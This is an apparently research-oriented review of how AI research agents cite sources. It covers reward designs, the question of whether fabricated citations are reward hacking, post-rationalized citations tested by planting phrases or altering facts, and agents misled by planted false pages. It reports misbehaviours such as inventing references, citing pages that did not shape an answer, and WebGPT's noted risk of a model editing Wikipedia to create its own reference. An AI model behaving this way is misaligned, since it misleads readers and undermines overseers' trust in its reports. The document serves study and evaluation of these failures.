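$$A_i = 2\,z(\text{outcome}) + 3\,z(\text{coverage}) - 1\,z(\text{redundancy})$$

where z standardizes each part within the group, so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.

With these weights, the reward can still favor citing every document. Suppose all attempts give the same answer, but half cite every document and cover all the facts, while the other half cite selectively and miss one fact. The first half get 3 − 1 = +2 and the second half get −2. The penalty discourages extra citations only when they add little or no coverage.

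Coverage also counts for wrong answers, and has more weight than the outcome. In the experiments with the mixed reward, giving wrong answers chain credit did serious damage. The difference may arise because this judge has the required facts, so an agent gets coverage credit only for evidence that belongs to the correct solution, whereas a chain score can be high for a wrong answer that happens to fit the constraints. But the two teams used different models and questions, and neither compared the two designs directly.

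The main aim of the method is to teach agents to say when they don't have enough information. Under outcome reward, a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both earn 0, so an agent never loses by guessing. Zhang, Fan and colleagues give a separate reward for abstaining, which starts from

$$r = 1 - \max(p,\ 0.05)^{\gamma}$$

Here p is the share of attempts in which an earlier version of the agent answered that question correctly. The "courage" factor, γ, controls how much the agent should prefer answering to abstaining. At γ = 0.2, abstaining earns 0.13 on a question the agent gets right half the time, and 0.45 on one it almost never gets right. Abstaining has the higher expected reward when the chance of a correct answer is below about one in four. During training, another adjustment lowers the reward if the agent abstains more often than expected and raises it if the agent abstains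 too rarely.

They trained a model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. The table gives average results for models that had first learned from examples how to search. The share of wrong answers can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
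| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 19.3% |
| Adjusted, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

The adjusted reward cut wrong answers by more than a third and reduced correct answers by only 2.3 points. The fixed reward of 0.2 prevented about as many wrong answers but reduced correct answers by 6.4 points.

Without the initial examples, a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining made the model abstain on 99.9% of questions and answer none correctly. The group comparison may explain why such a small reward had a large effect. If no attempt at a question is correct, an attempt that abstains has the highest reward in its group, and dividing by the standard deviation makes 0.05 count as much as 1 would.

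These results cover answers and abstentions but not citation quality, so they don't show how well the redundancy penalty worked. One of the printed runs shows how the need for a citation can improve an answer. The question was what happened to the Curonians, a Baltic people who lived where the mechanic Erich Zakowski was born. After two searches, the agent was ready to answer that they had merged with neighbouring tribes. But it had no source connecting them with East Prussia, Zakowski's birthplace, so it searched again and found the correct answer, that the Soviet Union had expelled the Curonians who remained there.

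### Are invented citations a form of reward hacking?

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure was meant to encourage. An invented reference could be an example, since it looks as good as a real one to anyone who does not check it. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested this idea in a pre-registered study, recording the predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data.

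The study used 900 questions about US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third asked for well-known works, a third for obscure but real ones, and a third for works that do not exist. Twelve open models answered without a search tool. They came from three families, each with a base model, trained only to continue text, and three later versions trained further to be useful assistants. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was invented.

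Among the models with further training, the fabrication rate rose from 34% with a neutral prompt to 74% when the prompt asked for at least two citations. The rate was about 45% when the prompt asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources, so length explains only part of the rise.

The rate for base models fell from 9% to 1%, but mainly because they rarely cited anything. Naboulsi then added three more models, including one base model, whose rate rose from 48% to 72%, so the rate does not fall for all base models.

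The exact rates are uncertain because they rely on a judge model. In a check of 150 citations, about one in five of those the model labeled as invented were real. The originally registered analysis showed a rise from 32% to 57%. Naboulsi switched to a corrected version after finding that the database check had accepted many invented citations as real.

Naboulsi also predicted, incorrectly, that further training would increase fabrication most on questions about obscure works. A model is unlikely to remember obscure works and cannot remember works that do not exist, but an honest answer would be different in the two cases. The model should behave similarly on both kinds of question if fabrication depends only on what it can remember, and differently if training rewarded fabrication.

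Fabrication rose about as much on the well-known questions as on the obscure ones, where it went from 5% in base models to 57% in the final versions. With twelve models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Using fifteen models raised that chance to 83%, and the estimated effect was then slightly in the opposite direction from the one expected.

Naboulsi also trained a simple model to choose between answers using only surface features, such as the number of citations and whether their format looked right. It chose the final version's answer over the base model's 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, that rate fell to 52%, close to chance. An evaluator that counts sources without checking them would therefore favour models that invent more sources.

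Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". The models may instead be following instructions, since a model that always tries to provide the sources it is asked for will invent them if it cannot look them up. The timing gives this explanation some support, because most of the rise had already happened by the end of the first stage of further training, in which models imitate example answers and receive no reward.

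The results may not carry over to research agents, which can look up real pages. Naboulsi leaves retrieval to future work, but cites an earlier study in which legal research tools with retrieval still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. An invented link gets no reward under the chain reward, so an agent that exploits it is more likely to overstate the evidence on a real page than to invent a page.

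Proving that a reward causes fabrication would require changing the reward during training and measuring the effect on fabrication. Zhang and colleagues compared outcome reward with the mixed reward and found that the agents cited and supported different amounts of evidence. But they did not measure how many claims or sources the agents invented, so no one has yet tested whether the reward causes fabrication in research agents.

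## Testing whether the cited source shaped the answer

An agent can score well on every check described so far by answering from memory and then finding a page that agrees, which is called post-rationalization. A researcher can't detect this from the response alone, and has to either change what the model reads and run it again or examine the model's internals.

### A definition and two conditions

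In December 2024, Wallat and colleagues proposed a definition of citation faithfulness. Suppose a model retrieves a set of documents A, writes a statement s and cites the document a. The citation is faithful if:

- a belongs to A, so the model retrieved it
- a supports s
- a causally affected s

A checker with the trajectory and a judge can test the first two requirements. For the third, the definition leads to two conditions that a faithful citation should meet:

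1. If someone alters the relevant information in a, the model should either write a different statement or reach the same one in another way, using other evidence or its memory.
2. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too.

The first condition is hard to test from outside the model. A model that repeats its answer after the alteration may never have used the page, or it may have used the page the first time and its memory the second time. Wallat and colleagues tested the second condition and left the first to later work.

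### Planting a phrase in another document

They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere had trained to write cited answers. It answered 1,444 real user questions, with five short Wikipedia passages for each. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model answers a question with citations. Asked who played Apollo Creed in "Rocky", it answers "Carl Weathers" and cites passages 1 and 2.
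2. The researchers copy the cited statement, which is typically about four tokens long, to the end of a different document. In this example, a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address now ends with "Carl Weathers".
3. The model answers the question again, with the altered document among its sources.
4. If the old statement reappears, the researchers check whether the model now cites the altered document for it. Here it cites passages 1 and 2 and the Nixon passage.

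| Document that received the phrase | Tests | Old statement reappeared | Altered document cited | Share cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The last column leaves out tests in which the old statement did not reappear. If those tests counted as passes, the shares would be 9%, 39% and 35%.

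The paper's headline claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness is stronger than this design can support. The 57% is the share of altered documents that were cited in the worst of three conditions, not the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary answers, where no documents have been altered.

The planted words also change the evidence. Even a careful reader could see a passage about the "Rocky" films that ends with "Carl Weathers" as weak support for the claim. In the printed example, the model kept its original citations and added one, so passages 1 and 2 may have shaped the answer both times. The result shows that the model attaches citations by matching words, but it doesn't show that the model answered from memory. Short names and titles are probably the easiest to match this way. The experiment tested only one model, from 2024.

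A revised version, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), tests whether the altered documents lacked the claim. For each case where the model had cited an altered document, the researchers gave it only that document. The model produced the old statement in 14% to 21% of these cases. When given only the documents it had originally cited, it did so in roughly 30% to 40%.

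The gap suggests that most altered documents did not contain the claim. But Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that the second figure is surprisingly low. Some of the original citations may have been unfaithful, or the model's wording may vary enough between runs to make the test noisy.

### A replication with a control

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, September 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The model had to give exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage could gain a citation only by displacing another. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in "The Dark Knight" and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, and the model cited that summary instead.

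When Khan and Bhuyan inserted the phrase into a relevant but uncited passage, the citation moved in 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cases on three datasets based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a dataset of web text. These rates are far below 57%. The one-citation rule and the different model may both contribute to the gap. Khan and Bhuyan also counted every test, including those where the answer changed, so 39% is the closer comparison.

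They added a control that measured how often the model would have cited the passage without the planted phrase. For uncited passages, the rate is essentially zero, because removing the phrase restores the original input. The control matters more for passages cited for something else. The researchers chose these passages because the model had already cited them, so the fact that it cited 79% to 90% of them somewhere in the new answer does not show that the phrase caused the citations. Counting only citations for the sentence in question gives 11% to 20%. Wallat and colleagues also looked at the specific statement, so citations for other statements should not explain their 55%.

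Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents, including Search-R1, that were trained from the same model with rewards based mainly on correct answers. Their rates were similar to the original model's. The only statistically significant difference was on web text, where one agent, R-Search, did 3 points worse. The study could reliably detect a change of about 7 points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. The agents could not search during the test, and they might cite differently when they choose their own pages.

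The replication doesn't establish what a moved citation means. The prompt told the model to use only the passages, and after the change the altered passage did contain the words, so the model may simply have been following instructions. Khan and Bhuyan mention this possibility but did not check by hand how often it applies.

*CITECHOICE* (2026) avoids that problem by changing only line breaks and list markers to turn the prose of 113 documents into lists. It estimated that this changed the citation rate by 6.7 percentage points. A page's layout can therefore affect whether a model cites it, even when the evidence is identical.

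### Altering the fact

The most direct test is to change a fact in the supplied passages and ask the question again. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) look for a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages, and replace it with a false one throughout the passages.

One of their questions is when the Seljuk Empire began and ended. The correct starting year is 1037, and the altered passages give 1866. The new answer could take several forms:

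| New answer | What it means |
|---|---|
| "1866" | The model followed the passages |
| "1037", citing the passages | The model relied on memory, and the cited passages contradict the answer |
| "1866, but this looks like an error, since the empire began in 1037" | The model read the passages and noticed the conflict |
| Neither year, or both without an objection | The test can't decide |

Qwen2.5-7B gave the second answer. It wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two passages.

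That still doesn't prove that the model ignored the passages the first time, when they agreed with its memory. It may have rejected 1866 because the date is absurd. The software treats a number as a year only from 1600 onwards and changes earlier ones by multiplying them, which is how the empire moved by eight centuries. A change to 1041 would have been a better test. When Abbas and colleagues varied the size of the change, models kept the original date more often as the false one became less plausible:

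| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B kept the original | Qwen2.5-14B kept the original |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

With changes of 18 to 40 years, the rate across six small open models ranged from 1.2% for the smallest to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for other claims. The rates exclude undecided cases, which were roughly a fifth of the total.

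The third kind of answer was common only in Qwen2.5-14B, where it made up about a quarter of all cases. Asked when the last season of "Jersey Shore" aired, the model gave the altered year, 2029, with a note that the dates seemed too high and could be an error. Abbas and colleagues count such answers as following the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%, so anyone who runs this test needs to decide in advance how to treat them.

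The original value also has to be removed from everything the model reads. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers changed the passages but not their titles. A passage could then refer to 2029 under the heading "2016 Summer Olympics", and a model that took its answer from the heading appeared to be using memory. Correcting this cut the rate of apparent memory use for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

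Abbas and colleagues also tried using entailment models, the automatic support checkers described earlier, to detect answers from memory, but the checkers did no better than chance. Their explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a page that agrees with it. That is a good explanation for ordinary answers, but not for this experiment, where the cited passages contradicted every answer from memory. A good checker should have rejected those citations, so the result is mainly evidence that these entailment models fail to detect wrong numbers.

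### Removing pages and asking without sources

A simpler test is to remove the cited page and ask the question again. *ProvenAI* (2026) gives the example "Were Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood of the same nationality?" The model correctly answered that both were American and cited the right documents. The researchers then removed the ten retrieved documents one at a time. Removing one of the cited documents made little difference, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or the citations. A change in the citations alone counted as an effect, so those seven documents may not have contributed any facts.

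Removal can also miss real influence. A model that read the same date on two pages can still give it after one page is removed. Abbas and colleagues compared removal methods with their altered-fact test, measuring how much each removal lowered the probability of the claim. Removing one passage at a time gave an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. *ContextCite* (2024), which estimates each source's influence from many random removals, scored 0.51 on the one model they tried. The altered-fact test is also imperfect, but it and the removal methods clearly measure different things.

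Another option is to ask the question without any sources. *ReflectFact* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes this step in a system that checks claims against supplied evidence. For each sub-question, such as which band recorded "Make Them Gold", a model answers once with the evidence and once without it. If the answers match, the system treats the answer given with the evidence as suspect, because it might have come from memory. The model must then answer again and quote the passage that supports its answer.

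If a model gives the same answer with and without the cited page, that is only grounds for suspecting that the page didn't shape the answer. Any capable model will give Berlin as the capital of Germany either way, so the match doesn't show whether it used the page or its memory. Results from Abbas and colleagues indicate how weak this evidence is. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested values without any passages, but when given altered passages, it produced the altered value in 191 of those cases and the remembered value in only 29.

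A checker learns more when the model cannot produce a value without the passages. Of the 205 such values, only 2.9% seemed to come from memory in the altered-fact test. Asking without sources is therefore an easy way to set aside claims that probably depended on the pages, leaving fewer for the altered-fact test.

The second half of the ReflectFact procedure is still open to post-rationalization, since a model that already has an answer can pick a quotation that agrees with it. The team tested the procedure by removing it and scoring the system's final verdicts. The scores fell by 0.6 to 1.2 points on one dataset and by 2.5 to 2.7 on the other, but this doesn't show whether the answers came from the evidence.

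### Looking inside the model

All these tests infer influence from what the model writes. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, instead examined the internal activity that determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds a citation. They asked it simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", and paired each one first with a document that contained the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and then with a similar sentence about something else.

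They then used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into the other at a chosen point. If the copied values make the model start or stop citing, that point plays a part in the decision. The effect of a patch is

$$\text{Score} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{irrelevant}}}{D_{\text{relevant}} - D_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

where D measures how strongly the model prefers an opening bracket, which starts a citation, to a full stop. A score of 1 means that the patch fully restored the tendency to cite, and 0 means that it had no effect.

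Citing depended on many components in different layers. Disrupting one could greatly reduce citing, but restoring one usually recovered only 10% to 30% of it. An important early step was matching names. The model's early layers marked "Uganda" in the question if the word had also appeared in the document. The question was identical in both runs, but copying the internal values at that one word from one run to the other could switch citing on or off.

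The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may use a separate process to decide whether to cite while it writes the answer. This would fit the planted-phrase experiments, where a matching name was enough to produce a citation.

The evidence for a separate process is indirect, because the study did not trace how the model produced the answer. The design may also exaggerate the role of names, because the irrelevant document was about something else entirely and a matching name was enough to tell the two versions apart. A stronger test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital.

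Adjusting the identified components changed the model's behaviour. Strengthening them restored more than 90% of missing citations on the simple questions, and weakening others removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. On multi-hop questions with several documents, strengthening the components raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. The study covers one small model, and the method requires access to internal values that companies do not provide for their commercial models.

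### Running the test on a research agent

The planted-phrase and altered-fact experiments used a fixed set of passages, whereas a research agent chooses what to read. A false date on one page may send it to different pages afterwards. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a way to handle this. It replaces one step in an agent's reasoning with a step that contradicts it, then runs the agent again from that point, so the later steps can change too. The same approach would work for a page that the agent reads:

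1. Choose an important claim and find the pages in the trajectory that contain it.
2. Replace the fact with a plausible false one in everything the tools return, including titles and search snippets. Apply the same change to any new pages the agent opens.
3. Run the agent again from just before it first saw the fact.
4. Run it several times from the same point without the change, to see how much its answers vary anyway.

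In the Kingston question, a checker could replace the St. Lawrence Parks Commission with an invented roads board in the pages the agent reads. If the agent reports the board, it got the answer from those pages. If it still names the commission, it probably knew the answer or worked it out from something the checker missed. Changing facts about the hospital or the city might not affect the answer, because an agent can skip those steps. The test doesn't require access to the model's internal values, so a checker who controls the search tools could also use it on a commercial model.

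### Does it matter how the claim arose?

These tests take effort, and one can reasonably argue that readers don't need them. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support a claim, from contributive attribution, which identifies sources that caused the model to write it. Only the second depends on the model. A page stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany supports that sentence whether a language model or a person wrote it.

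A reader who opens the cited page and finds the claim has the evidence, however the model came to write the sentence. Likewise, a doctor who remembers a dose and then looks up a reference for it has not misled anyone. Following a source can even make an answer worse. When Abbas and colleagues changed the release year of the first iPhone in the source passages, Qwen2.5-7B followed them and reported that Apple released it in 1967.

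On the other side, Wallat and colleagues worry that readers in law and medicine who can't confirm that a source supports an answer will trust the answer too much if they assume it came from the cited documents. Van Dort and Heuss add that the people who depend most on AI for information may be the least able to check it. Both papers cite a study in which misleading explanations increased people's trust, but Wallat and colleagues accept that nobody has shown the same effect for misleading citations.

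Post-rationalized citations can also hide selective use of sources. Suppose an agent retrieves five pages, only two of which support the answer it remembers. If it has already settled on that answer, it may cite just those two, and a reader who opens them will find full support. Similarly, a model that learned a legal rule may keep stating it after the rule has changed, and will often find an old page that supports it.

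The first argument seems right for simple facts that a reader can confirm. It is weaker when the answer depends on weighing many documents, because opening the cited page can't show whether the agent would have answered differently with different evidence. The altered-fact test checks this directly. But an agent could base its answer entirely on one page and ignore four others, and its citation would still be faithful. Faithfulness also doesn't help a reader tell whether the agent misunderstood the page.

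Worledge and colleagues conclude that fields such as law and medicine need both kinds of attribution. Knowing which source influenced a wrong claim can also help developers find the page the model misread.

Wallat and colleagues propose that a model answering from memory should omit the citation or list "model memory" as the source. Omitting the citation would deprive the reader of a page that might confirm the claim, so it would be better to keep the link and label it as confirmation found afterwards. Software can't yet apply such labels reliably. More than half of the claims that Abbas and colleagues' best detector flagged as coming from memory had followed the passages.

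## When a well-cited answer is false

An answer can pass every test described so far, even the test of whether the source influenced it, and still be false. The tests compare the answer with its sources, so they can't detect mistakes in those sources, and most of them miss evidence that the answer leaves out.

### The first evidence

In 2022, Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Raters accepted 59.3% of its answers as plausible and supported when they saw the supporting quotations, but accepted only 22.4% of the same answers as true when they saw the benchmark's lists of right and wrong answers instead. At least 62% of the supported answers were therefore false, even if every true answer was also supported.

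Quoting evidence did not make the model more truthful on these questions. The original Gopher model, which answered without quotations, gave true answers 31.0% of the time, partly because it gave uninformative answers more often than GopherCite did. The two models gave answers that were both true and informative at almost the same rate, 21.2% for Gopher and 22.2% for GopherCite.

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters marked both answers as supported, although their comments suggest they knew the claims were untrue. They did reject an answer, taken from a humorous article on palm reading, that people without a heart line are heartless.

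Menick and colleagues blame the format for part of the problem. If no page states that Red Bull can't make anyone grow wings, a model has nothing to quote to support the true answer. GopherCite did better on the myth that people use only a small part of their brains, because articles debunking it exist.

WebGPT tended to accept the assumptions in a question, which was an early sign of the one-sided choice of references that Nakano and colleagues had warned about. For example, when asked whether a person who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true, based on an unreliable website. WebGPT was still more truthful overall than GPT-3 without a browser, but Nakano and colleagues expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions.

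The WebGPT paper also describes a risk from models that can fill in web forms. Such a model might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own claim, and training would reward this if the model happened to try it. WebGPT couldn't do this, because it could only send searches and follow existing links.

### Wrong, outdated and humorous sources

Readers can easily catch the Red Bull and *Fahrenheit 451* errors by checking what kind of text the cited page contains. A slogan, a novel or a joke can state a claim without being evidence for it.

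Outdated pages are harder to spot because they were once correct. A 1985 atlas that lists Bonn as the capital of West Germany was accurate when it appeared, but an agent may quote it word for word and still be wrong about Germany's capital today. Checking a citation therefore also requires comparing the page's date with the date the claim refers to, then searching for a newer version.

A page from a reputable publisher can still be out of date. For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) collected 1,517 references from nine chat assistants in July 2025 and scored each from 1 to 4 on five qualities, including authority, accuracy and how current it was. On average, references from Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS ranked third for authority (3.02) but last for how current they were (1.76). Those from Qwen3 ranked second for authority (3.22)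 but last for accuracy (2.27).

Part of the Qwen3 result may come from the scoring method. A reference that did not exist got the lowest score for accuracy, but its authority score was based on the details the assistant supplied, so an invented article in a famous journal could still score well for authority. The scores are also one author's judgements, which a second author then agreed to, so I would treat them as a rough guide.

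If a page is wrong, the best check is to find the record behind it, such as the official register or the original dataset. A list of approved publishers would not be enough because, as Menick and colleagues point out, even Wikipedia contains errors and no such list could cover every subject.

### Planted pages

*DRNOISE* (2026) tests what happens when one false page enters a collection of otherwise truthful records. Its 100 tasks use records written for the benchmark. One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. An agent can work out that the answer is Brindle Components by combining directories, certificate entries and delivery records. Two separate sets of records lead to this answer, but no single document states it.

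Each agent attempts every task both with and without a short document in the collection that directly states a wrong answer. For the supplier task, this document is a review in a trade publication that names Orison Fabrication as the company meeting both conditions, although the other records contradict it.

| Model | Correct without the false page | Correct with it | Solved tasks that switched to the false answer |
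|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

An agent that answers "Orison Fabrication" and cites the review would pass a citation check, because the page exists, is on topic and states the claim. The page probably influenced the answer too, since most of the agents usually answered correctly without it. The check might even favour the wrong answer, because a single page states it, while a checker has to piece the right answer together from several records.

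The agents failed even though the truth was available. In all 100 of GPT-5.4's runs with the false page, its searches also returned at least one truthful record. But it searched less, 4.5 times per task instead of 7.1, and retrieved a complete set of records in only 16 runs instead of 45. In one run of the supplier task, the agent had already retrieved enough to identify Brindle Components and still gave the false answer.

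Further tests on GPT-5.4 changed one thing at a time. The first row is the baseline for the others.

| Condition, with the false page present | Correct answers | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions, trade review | 12% | 84.0% |
| General instruction to verify evidence | 28% | 69.1% |
| Instructions to check summaries against records (two versions) | 67% and 64% | 19.8% and 21.0% |
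| False claim in an anonymous forum post | 35% | 54.3% |
| False claim in an official audit report | 12% | 82.7% |
| One set of records replaced by a page stating the true answer | 63% | 35.8% |
| All the task's records supplied, no searching | 91% | 8.0% |

The specific instructions worked much better than the general one, but they describe the trap, so they might help less when a developer doesn't know what kind of false page to expect. The last two rows suggest that the test is harsher than much ordinary research, because on the open web a true answer often appears directly on some page. With such a page available, GPT-5.4 answered most tasks correctly, but it still followed the false page in more than a third of the tasks it had previously solved.

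Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in long reports in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and had a language model write documents supporting it. They added these documents to the search results of two open-source research agents, each running on three models. A report counted as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own. No reports did so without the documents, and 54.7% did when one was added.

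When the documents arrived just before the agent wrote its report, 85.5% of reports adopted the conclusion, compared with 40.5% to 44.2% when the documents entered before or during the research. Documents written like academic papers misled 61.0% of reports, and those written like social media posts misled 37.5%.

Five models with web search had classified all of these documents as misleading when they examined each one separately. Three of these models also powered the agents that the documents misled. A checker can therefore give a model an important claim by itself and ask whether it is true.

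However, that second search needs different sources. Zhu and colleagues had an agent check the finished report claim by claim, but it searched the same collection, false documents included. In tests on one of the two frameworks, the check cut the share of misled reports from 60–76% to 20–58%, depending on the model. Adding an instruction to verify evidence during the research changed the range to 15–62%. For one model, the two defences together did worse than either one alone.

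Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, and current rates may be different.

### Evidence that the answer leaves out

A reader who sees only the trade review in the *DRNOISE* example has no reason to doubt it. The evidence against it is in the trajectory, among records the agent retrieved but did not use. Menick and colleagues describe the same problem in science, where a study can look convincing to someone who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. The one-sided answers that Venkit and colleagues counted are a milder version of this problem.

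A checker can look for missing evidence by reading the pages the agent opened but did not cite, then searching for the opposite of the claim. For a medical study, that means searching for failed replications as well as the treatment. The GopherCite and WebGPT teams both suggested automating this with debate, in which one model defends a claim and another looks for evidence against it.

### A bad conclusion from good premises

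Sometimes the cited facts are correct but the agent draws the wrong conclusion from them. To create wrong answers for an experiment, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) asked ChatGPT to explain why more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The response gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Each figure could be properly cited, but together they make Brazil's share about half.

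To check the conclusion as a separate claim, a person writes down the premises, sets aside the agent's explanation and works out what follows. For the Brazil example, this takes one division. The same procedure takes longer when the premises come from studies with different definitions or from different years.

Some readers notice such contradictions. Participants in the experiment gave the right answer 30.3% of the time when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent.

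### A second entity that fits

The supplier question asks for the one supplier that met both conditions. Certificate and delivery records can show that Brindle Components met them, but not that it was the only one. To establish that, a checker needs a complete list of suppliers and a complete record of each one's March deliveries. *DRNOISE* requires this information for every task of this kind, because a company missing from the search results may still exist.

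The same applies to each condition. Three on-time deliveries don't show that a company met the condition if it made a fourth in March, and an agent could cite all three accurately without seeing the fourth. Ruling out a wrong answer is also easier than establishing the right one. One late delivery rules out Orison Fabrication, but Brindle Components is still only one of the remaining candidates.

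If a complete list of candidates exists, the checker should test every one. Otherwise, it helps to search for the description again without naming the proposed answer, and to say in the report that the answer fits but other candidates may too. The chain score doesn't include a check for other candidates, so "the Havel" could earn full marks for the river in Germany's capital.

### True claims with bad citations or none

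A claim can be true even if its citation fails a check. The agent may have cited the wrong page, as with the night-life page in the Berlin example, and a new search will often find a better one.

Other true claims are hard to support with any quotation. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". No page is likely to state this, so a checker would have to look up every president's occupations. Their other example is that less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word "foam", which someone could establish only by counting. For negative claims, they suggest letting an opponent search for a counterexample and accepting the claim if the opponent finds none.

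An agent that deletes every statement it can't support with a quotation would lose some that are true and useful. It would do better to label such statements as unsupported and explain how a reader could check them.

### How much a pass is worth

How far a pass should raise confidence in an answer depends on how often wrong answers pass too. Let p be the probability that an answer is right before the check, a the share of right answers that pass, and b the share of wrong answers that pass. Bayes' rule gives

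$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

Suppose an agent answers 70% of questions correctly, and 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong answers pass the citation check. Out of 1,000 answers, 630 right ones and 90 wrong ones pass, so the probability that a passing answer is right is 630/720, or about 88%. The table shows how this changes with b.

| Wrong answers that pass | Probability of being right after a pass | Probability of being right after a failure |
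|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 21% |
| 30% | 88% | 25% |
| 60% | 78% | 37% |
| 80% | 72% | 54% |
| 90% | 70% | 70% |

When 80% of wrong answers pass, a pass raises the probability that an answer is right by only two percentage points, but a failure lowers it from 70% to 54%. In the last row, right and wrong answers pass equally often, so the result of the check doesn't change that probability.

Before the check, 22.4% of GopherCite's TruthfulQA answers were true. In the best case, where every true answer was supported, about 48% of the false ones were supported too. By this rough calculation, at most 38% of the supported answers were true. TruthfulQA questions target common misconceptions, so these rates should not apply to ordinary questions.

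Passing a citation check can make an answer less likely to be right. Suppose that, in a situation like the *DRNOISE* tasks, 95% of wrong answers pass because a planted page states them, while only 50% of right answers pass because their evidence is scattered. A pass then lowers the probability that an answer is right from 70% to about 55%.

Developers can estimate a and b by running the check on questions with known answers. They should do this separately for each kind of question, because b will be higher wherever false pages are common.

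### Several pages from one origin

Readers often feel safer when several sources agree. Suppose a page on the subject supports a right answer 90% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. Each independent supporting page then triples the odds that the answer is right. One page raises the probability from 70% to 88%, as in the second row of the table, and three pages in total raise it to 98%.

If the second and third pages copied the first, they add nothing and the probability stays at 88%. If each of them has an 80% chance of being a copy, it supports a right answer with probability

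$$0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.98$$

and a wrong one with probability

$$0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.86$$

These figures are so close that three supporting pages give only 90%.

The experiment by Zhu and colleagues is close to a test of copied sources, because all the false documents for a task repeated one invented conclusion under the names of different institutions. One false document misled Google's Gemini Deep Research in 27% of its reports, and three misled it in 54%. The open-source agents were misled more often by one document, in 54.7% of reports on average, but their rate rose only to 61.0% with three and fell slightly with four and five. The researchers gave Gemini the documents as user-supplied sources, so it may have given them more weight than ordinary search results.

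A checker can detect copies by following each page's references back to their original sources, then counting those sources instead of the pages. Shared figures, unusual phrases and mistakes also suggest copying, and publication dates can show which page came first.

Asking a second assistant doesn't solve the problem, since it may rely on the same pages. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) summarizes several audits of the sources that AI search systems cite. One audit, of more than 366,000 citations from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google systems, found that the providers chose different sources but that their citations were concentrated in similar ways. Another found little overlap between the sources of Google Search, Google's AI Overviews and Gemini. Even when two assistants cite different pages, both pages may have copied a third, so a checker has to look at the pages.

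### What readers do with citations

Citations make readers trust an answer more, and their quality often makes little difference. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI-generated search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Reference links raised both trust and willingness to share the answer, and the increase was the same for valid links as for invalid ones, which included broken and invented links.

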